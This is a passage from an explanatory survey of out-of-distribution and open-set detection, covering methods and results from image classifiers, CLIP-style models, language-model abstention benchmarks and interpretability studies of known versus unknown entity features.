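A later test shows that MixOE is not always the better choice. Fleischmann, Bennette and Inkawhich (2023), in *Establishing baselines and introducing TernaryMixOE for fine-grained out-of-distribution detection*, compared the methods on aircraft and on satellite images of ships. The known classes of ship were military, and the novel ones were mostly civilian.

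| Training | Aircraft accuracy | Aircraft AUROC | Ship accuracy | Ship AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 85.6% | 93.8% | 87.8% |
| Outlier Exposure | 91.1% | 84.2% | 94.1% | 95.4% |
| MixOE | 93.2% | 89.6% | 95.2% | 92.0% |

MixOE was more accurate than ordinary training on both datasets, but plain Outlier Exposure was better at detecting new ships. Fleischmann and colleagues suggest that blending works less well when the known images are satellite views and the outliers are mostly ground-level photographs. The ships also vary a lot in how much detail they show.

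### Placeholders for unseen classes

PROSER, the method Zhou, Ye and Zhan propose in *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition*, doesn't require collecting outliers. It adds one or more "unknown" outputs to a trained network. Part of the training teaches the network to give the correct class the highest logit for each known image, and an unknown output the next highest. A blackbird might then get 8 for blackbird, 4 for unknown and 2 for song thrush. The unknown output acts as a threshold that can vary from one image to the next, and the network rejects a bird when no known class scores higher than that threshold.

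PROSER also makes its own stand-ins. It takes images from two different known classes, blends the numbers they produce halfway through the network, and trains the network to label the result unknown. Blending at this stage is meant to avoid mixtures that resemble a third known class, which might happen if the pixels were blended. PROSER then adjusts the unknown output so that the network accepts 95% of known validation images.

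When Zhou and colleagues held out four of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, PROSER had an AUROC of 89.1%, compared with 67.7% for softmax confidence. On TinyImageNet, the figures were 69.3% and 57.7%. Closed-set accuracy hardly changed, falling from 92.8% to 92.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.2% to 52.1% on TinyImageNet.

However, Zhou and colleagues took the AUROC figures for softmax from earlier papers, so part of the gain may come from other differences in the networks or training. Stronger ordinary networks have since done better. Wang and colleagues' network reached 81.3% on TinyImageNet using the largest logit. Bisgin and colleagues tested their own version of PROSER on ordinary networks. On the hunting dogs, its AUROC was 79.8%, higher than softmax confidence's but well below the largest logit's 85.2%. On the easier test with all dog breeds, it did no better than softmax confidence.

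### Rare skin conditions as stand-ins

Medicine is a more natural source of stand-ins, because doctors often have a few examples of many rare conditions. Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, used 14,427 cases, each with up to six photographs. The 26 most common skin conditions were the known classes. Another 199 conditions had fewer than 100 cases each, sometimes only one, which was too few for a classifier to learn to diagnose them reliably. They put 68 of these rare conditions in the training set, 66 in the validation set and 65 in the test set. No rare condition appeared in more than one set, so the test measured how well the network detected conditions it had never seen.

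Instead of a single catch-all class, their method gives each rare training condition its own output. The novelty score is the total probability of all these outputs, so a new condition can get a high score without closely matching any one of them. The training loss is

loss = L_fine + λ L_coarse,

where L_fine is the usual loss for naming the exact condition and L_coarse is the loss for deciding only whether the case is common or rare. The table compares this with simpler methods on the same pretrained network.

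| Training | Accuracy on common conditions | AUROC for unseen conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Common conditions only, softmax confidence | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| Outlier Exposure | 68.2% | 72.9% |
| One catch-all class | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| One output per rare condition (λ = 0) | 75.6% | 78.3% |
| The same, with λ = 0.1 | 74.0% | 79.4% |
| The same, with λ = 1 | 50.5% | 71.3% |

Outlier Exposure, which only trains the network to give uncertain predictions for rare conditions, did little to improve detection and slightly reduced accuracy. Training the network to identify each rare condition improved both. This fits the earlier evidence that finer labels preserve useful features, although the rare cases also added about 13% more training data. Putting too much weight on distinguishing common from rare conditions made the network worse at both tasks.

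With three other kinds of pretraining, the method with λ = 0.1 detected unseen conditions better than a catch-all class did, but it was 2.3 to 5.3 points less accurate. Roy and colleagues kept the version of each network with the best AUROC on the validation set. In those three cases, AUROC and accuracy peaked at different points in training, so selecting by AUROC may explain some of the lost accuracy.

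Variety among the stand-ins seemed to matter. AUROC rose from 73.1% with 17 rare conditions to 77.4% with 34 and 79.4% with all 68. It showed no clear sign of levelling off, though the number of cases rose too. Combining five networks gave an AUROC of 83.0% and an accuracy of 76.3%. The stand-ins came from the same clinics as the test cases, so they were unusually representative. Even so, the combined system would rank an unseen condition as more familiar than a common one in about one pair in six.

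### What no detector can guarantee

Choosing stand-ins means guessing which unknown inputs will appear. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that a detector needs some such assumption. Their theorem covers any detector that scores each input and decides from that score alone, even if the score is based on the exact distribution of known inputs. For every such detector, there are novel inputs on which it does no better than chance.

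Let P be the distribution of known inputs and φ(x) the score of input x. Because φ reduces a whole image to one number, many different images can have the same score. It is therefore possible to construct another distribution, Q, that produces each score exactly as often as P does but chooses differently among the images that share it. If the detector rejects inputs whose scores fall in a set R, then

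Pr(φ(x) ∈ R when x comes from Q) = Pr(φ(x) ∈ R when x comes from P).

The detector rejects the same share of novel and known inputs at every threshold, so its AUROC is 50%. The proof requires only that, within some range of scores that known inputs get, different inputs can have the same score.

One example uses points on a plane, drawn from a round Gaussian cloud centred on zero. Each point's score is the cloud's density there, which depends only on distance from the centre. Moving every point onto a diagonal line without changing that distance leaves the distribution of scores the same, even though the original points fill the plane. For instance, (3, 4), which is 5 from the centre, moves to about (3.54, 3.54). A detector that measured distance from the line would separate the two groups almost perfectly, but it would fail on some other distribution.

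The theorem implies that each detector fails on some distribution, but not that a particular detector fails on ring ouzels. Some of these distributions differ from P in ways that may not matter in practice. For example, the original cloud could have produced any point on the diagonal, so the "novel" points are known inputs in unusual proportions, as if a bird classifier received only male blackbirds.

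Assumptions about the novel inputs make better guarantees possible. If no novel input could have come from P, a detector that used the exact density of P would be perfect, because every novel input would have zero density under P. If a developer also knows how the novel inputs are distributed, the ratio of the two densities gives the best possible detector. Stand-ins offer a practical way to approximate that detector, but the quality of the approximation depends on how closely they resemble the real unknowns.

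Real systems have to estimate these densities, and a tiny error can ruin detection. Suppose there are a million equally likely known inputs and 10,000 novel ones. If a model wrongly assigns 1% of its probability evenly to the novel inputs, each gets a probability of 1 in a million, while each known input gets only 0.99 in a million. The model therefore ranks every novel input as more familiar than every known one, but its average log loss on known inputs is only 0.01 above the best possible value of about 13.82. This example is about models of the inputs rather than classifiers, but it shows that a model can be extremely precise on known data and completely wrong about novelty without overfitting to particular classes.

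### Whether accuracy has to fall

A reject option doesn't have to make a classifier worse at naming known classes. If a separate network decides what to reject, as in Wilkie and colleagues' combined system, closed-set accuracy does not change. When one network does both jobs, the change in accuracy depends on the method. In the dermatology study, it ranged from a gain of 6.5 points, when the network learned to name rare conditions, to a loss of 18.6 points, when training put too much weight on separating common conditions from rare ones. The catch-all class lowered accuracy on hunting dogs by 2.7 points. The largest losses came from avoidable choices, such as conflicting training targets or too much weight on rejection.

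Rejecting some known inputs is harder to avoid. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also prove that if the range of novel inputs overlaps with that of known ones, every detector makes some errors. If a branch hides a ring ouzel's white band, its photograph may be indistinguishable from one of a blackbird, and the system then has to accept both or reject both. More informative features can make such cases rarer, but where the photographs are the same, rejecting more ring ouzels means also rejecting some blackbirds.

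## Large pretrained models and inputs outside their lists

Most of the classifiers discussed so far learned from at most about a thousand classes. Other models train on huge collections of internet images and text, which cover most things a user is likely to photograph. These models still often mislabel inputs outside the list of classes they are given, because they choose their answer from that list. Missing training data is therefore not the only cause of such errors.

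### How a list closes an open model

CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model, has two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers and the other does the same for text. Training on captioned images makes the numbers similar when the image and text match. To classify a photograph, a user supplies a list of names and puts each into a phrase such as "a photo of a blackbird". CLIP then picks the name whose phrase has the highest cosine similarity to the image.

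Suppose CLIP gives a photograph of a ring ouzel a similarity of 0.33 to "ring ouzel", 0.30 to "blackbird", 0.27 to "song thrush" and 0.22 to "robin". Before applying softmax, it divides the similarities by a small constant, here 0.01. With all four names on the list, the output is "ring ouzel" at 95%. If the user leaves out "ring ouzel", the output is "blackbird", also at 95%.

In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) treat an input as novel if its class is missing from the user's list, even if the model saw that class in training. They tested six image-and-text classifiers on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Each classifier labelled every photograph twice, once with all 1,000 class names available and once with the correct name removed. In the second round, every available label was wrong, so each photograph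 counted as a false acceptance unless a threshold rejected it.

With the best score for each classifier, the AUROC for separating correct labels from false acceptances was between 80% and 85%. At a threshold that kept 95% of the correct labels, precision was 46% to 58%. A threshold strict enough for 95% precision kept at most 11% of the correct labels.

The low precision is partly due to the test design, because half of the inputs were novel. But the published counts also imply that the classifiers accepted between 53% and 69% of the novel images at the threshold that kept 95% of correct labels, and this rate does not depend on the share of novel inputs. Rabinowitz and colleagues found 39% to 64% for an ordinary ImageNet classifier at the same kind of threshold. The novel images were probably harder to detect in the newer test, because removing the name of one dog breed leaves more than a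 hundred other breeds on the list. For novel images that are less similar to the known classes, such as textures and landscapes, *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an average AUROC of 91% for a CLIP-based detector.

Miller and colleagues compared softmax confidence with raw cosine similarity on five classifiers, and softmax confidence had the higher AUROC on all five. In ordinary networks, the largest logit often beat softmax. The results probably differ because cosine similarity, unlike an ordinary logit, ignores the length of the feature vector.

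Adding names to the list may not solve the problem. When Miller and colleagues added names from WordNet that were related to the known classes, though not their closest relatives, accuracy and novelty detection both got worse as the list grew. They also tried adding random strings of letters, such as "braxl", and rejected any image whose best match was one of these strings. The table shows the effect of adding 2,500 random strings, before any threshold is applied.

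| Classifier | Accuracy, original list | Accuracy, with random strings | Novel images accepted, with random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1% | 57.3% | 70% |
| SigLIP | 75.7% | 69.0% | 52% |
| ImageBind | 76.8% | 68.4% | 46% |
| LanguageBind | 78.5% | 69.1% | 42% |

The strings caught many false acceptances but also lowered accuracy by several points. In some models, most of the images they caught already had low confidence, so a threshold could have rejected them without the strings.

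The more accurate classifiers were also better at rejecting images of missing classes. Miller and colleagues show this with the area under the precision-recall curve. This measure exaggerates the link, because an accurate classifier produces more correct labels, which raises its precision even with the same 50,000 false acceptances. AUROC doesn't have this problem, and with softmax confidence it also rose, from 79.7% for CLIP to 83.9% for LanguageBind. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports a similar link among CLIP models trained on data from the same source. Among seven object detectors, however, Miller and colleagues found no clear link, and the most accurate detector had the worst open-set score.

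### Tuning on an incomplete list

Further training on a short list of names can cause something close to the overfitting in the original claim. *Vocabulary-Incomplete Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (Qin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of researchers who adapt an image-and-text model to monitor certain species, using unlabelled photographs that also show species missing from their list. In a common method, the model labels the photographs itself and is then trained on its most confident labels. Some of the missing species get listed names, and training on these mistakes biases the model further towards the listed names. Even if the researchers add the missing names later, the model tends to give those species names from the original list. Qin and colleagues call this "vocabulary overfitting".

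Qin and colleagues group the photographs into twice as many clusters as there are names, drop the smallest clusters and train on the rest as extra classes without names. On a collection of textures, this method beat the best earlier one by 5 percentage points at keeping omitted classes out of the listed ones, and by 10 points at naming them correctly. Training changes only a short learned prompt that accompanies every name, so the image features stay the same. The bias they describe therefore lies in how the model matches images to names, and the features need not have lost any information.

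Novel classes that differ from known ones only in detail are also hard to recognize as new. In *The Finer the Better*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) add fine visual details to the prompt for each known class and train another prompt for "unknown". They keep the "unknown" prompt close to the known prompts but away from images of known classes. They also generate artificial images that look like a known class overall but differ in places. They report average gains over earlier methods of about 3% in accuracy and 5% in a score that combines accuracy on known and unknown classes. These gains come from the whole method, not from the finer descriptions alone.

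### When the model may have seen the "new" class

An ordinary classifier's training images usually include none from classes missing from its labels, but CLIP may have trained on images of a class that is missing from the user's list. For such models, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) replaces the usual definition of OOD with one like Miller and colleagues', under which an input is OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user has named. A ring ouzel can therefore be OOD even if CLIP has trained on thousands of captioned photographs of ring ouzels.

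This makes benchmark results harder to interpret. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) warns that most tests use common objects that overlap with CLIP's training data. A model may then confuse a novel image with a known class because of categories it learned earlier. Some methods also use prompts containing "no" or "not", and may identify the supposedly new class directly instead of inferring that it is new. A good score obtained this way is weak evidence of how the model will handle objects it has never seen. The survey recommends more specialised test images, such as tissue samples and satellite photographs.

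Results on specialised images are weaker. *ICONIC-444* (2026) tested three CLIP-based detectors with industrial images, on a task chosen to be simple. These detectors generally did worse than specialised detectors, and CLIP was also poor at naming the known classes.

Pretraining can also interfere with methods that use stand-ins for unknown inputs. Wang and colleagues tuned CLIP with Outlier Exposure, using outliers from a collection of 15 million images that CLIP had already trained on. Detection of unknown inputs got worse, probably because the tuning pushed away images that CLIP had learned to represent well.

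Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) define "unknown" separately for each model in *What Remains OOD?*. They paired 30,752 images with 553 concepts, including fictional things, culturally specific objects and unusual viewpoints. A model recognises a concept if the similarity between the image and the concept's name exceeds a threshold. They used 2,000 reference images to set each model's threshold so that only about 5% of those images exceeded it for any of the concepts.

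The 37 models recognised between 1% and 80% of the pairs, and between 0.5% and 60% of a harder subset. On that subset, recognition averaged 48% for models released in 2022, 41% for 2023, 51% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, so newer models were not consistently better. The rates are low partly because Luo and colleagues chose the harder images for their low similarity to their names in one CLIP model. The test also measures missed recognition, not false acceptance, so it doesn't show whether a picture that fails to match its own name strongly matches a wrong one or matches nothing.

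### When every option is wrong

A language model can say in words that it declines to choose any option on a list. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, tested how reliably models do this, with a design much like Miller and colleagues'. They took 1,118 mathematics questions with ten options each, removed the correct option and told the models to abstain if none of the others was right. A correct choice would earn four points, a wrong choice would lose one, and abstaining would score zero.

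A model might choose a wrong option because it can't solve the problem, so Kim and Jung also did an analysis using only the questions that the model had answered correctly every time with the full list. The table shows six of the nine models.

| Model | Accuracy with the full list | Wrong option chosen, all questions | Wrong option chosen, questions solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
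| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 31.0% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

Across all nine models, the rank correlation between accuracy and abstention was about +0.3. It should be negative if accuracy made models worse at rejecting a bad list, though nine models are too few to establish a trend.

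The instructions had a much larger effect than the penalty. When told about the penalty but not that every option might be wrong, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 31% of the questions it had solved, compared with 9% under the fuller instructions. Raising the penalty from half a point to two points made almost no difference. Much of the problem therefore seems to be an assumption that one of the options must be right. Mathematics may also be an easy case. Kim and Jung found that GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option on 47% of 340 questions from many subjects, even with the fuller instructions.

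In experiments, language models and image classifiers both often choose a wrong answer after researchers remove the right one. The causes may differ, because a language model can work out an answer, fail to find it among the options and pick the closest one, while a classifier that only compares scores doesn't work out an answer first.

A catch-all option can produce the opposite error. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) tested language models on sorting requests to an IT help desk, with "Miscellaneous" among the categories. In seven of eight set-ups, the most common mistake was labeling a request "Miscellaneous" when it belonged in a more specific category. The models' scores also did a poor job of separating wrong labels from right ones, so a cautious threshold avoided most mistakes mainly by leaving nearly all requests unsorted.

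*TAMEing the Open-World Personalization* (Hong, Lang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that builds its own list of a user's pets and belongings. Such an assistant can mislabel a new cat as one already on the list, which adds false details to the old record. It can also mislabel a familiar cat as new and split that cat's history between two records.

### Invented terms and names

For a model with no list of known classes, the nearest equivalent of a false acceptance is an answer about something that does not exist. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented 62,411 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones. They kept only those that did not appear in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A later web search suggested that 4.6% of a sample did exist, but excluding these did not change the findings. They tested 23 models without web search and counted any reply that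 didn't decline the question as a hallucination. The table gives the rates for about 1,000 invented terms.

| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" | "Where was it discovered?" and similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7% | 37% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11% | 51% | 22% |
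| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 85% |

The models did much better when asked directly whether something existed than when the question assumed that it did. Newer and larger models were not always more reliable. On questions about meaning and place, Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the larger Llama model did worse than the smaller one.

The hallucination rates for questions about meaning probably overstate the problem. One of the invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a drug, so a model could reasonably explain the term as skin inflammation it causes, but the test counts this explanation as a hallucination. That answer is easier to justify than one that gives a specific place of discovery.

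The models that declined most often on invented concepts also tended to decline more often on common real ones. Some of their apparent reliability may therefore come from general caution, just as a strict threshold rejects both novel and known inputs. Models also responded to invented concepts much as they did to rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question and dataset, abstention rates on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with those on rare concepts and 0.31 with those on common ones. This suggests that abstention depends more on how familiar a concept is to the model than on whether the concept exists.

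A model can also be familiar with things that aren't real. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes newly invented claims from claims about fictional places and diseases, which may have appeared in a model's training data. A test that mixed the two would include both inputs that are new to the model and inputs that it may recognise.

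Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helps commercial assistants decline questions about invented concepts, because it returns no matches. Search is less useful for rare real concepts, because it finds a few pages that the model may misinterpret. Some confidential settings also do not allow web search.

### Features that mark a name as known

Researchers have begun to identify what inside a language model determines whether it answers or declines. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied Gemma 2, a family of models from Google, with questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that approximates a network's internal numbers as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary.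 For each pattern, they calculated

separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it.

Across all four subjects, some patterns were active almost only for known entities, and others almost only for unknown ones. For example, the "known" pattern was active for "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while the "unknown" pattern was active for "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

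To test whether these patterns affect the answers, they changed the model's internal numbers x to

x_new = x + αd,

where d is the direction of a pattern and α is its strength. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the "unknown" pattern made the smallest Gemma 2 model decline almost every time. In one example, it also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" pattern reduced refusals only slightly, but in another example it led the model to invent details about a player who doesn't exist. Removing the "unknown" pattern from the model's weights reduced refusals much more.

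These results show that the patterns can influence whether the model answers, but the changes were large, with the added pattern about twice the size of the internal numbers it changed. The effects were also weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1. Ferrando and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. Adding the "unknown" pattern reduced the name's influence on later layers, which normally use the name to retrieve facts.

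Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, an internal circuit makes the model reply that it lacks enough information. When a question is about a well-known person, such as Michael Jordan, a "known entity" feature suppresses this circuit and the model answers. For the unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin", the circuit stays active and the model declines. When researchers activated the "known answer" features or suppressed the features that favour refusal, the model fairly consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.

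The same mistake can happen without any intervention. If the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, the "known entity" feature may still suppress the refusal, and the model then produces a plausible but made-up answer. Anthropic cautions that its methods capture only a fraction of the model's computation, so other mechanisms may contribute.

A partly familiar name is a little like a ring ouzel that a classifier labels as a blackbird, and the familiarity hypothesis describes image classifiers in similar terms. But neither study tested an image classifier, so this is only an analogy. An ordinary classifier has no default refusal to suppress, and the language-model features seem to indicate whether the model can recall facts about a name, not whether an input belongs to a known class. Neither study varied how much a model had learned about familiar names, so they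 do not show whether greater knowledge makes these errors more or less common.
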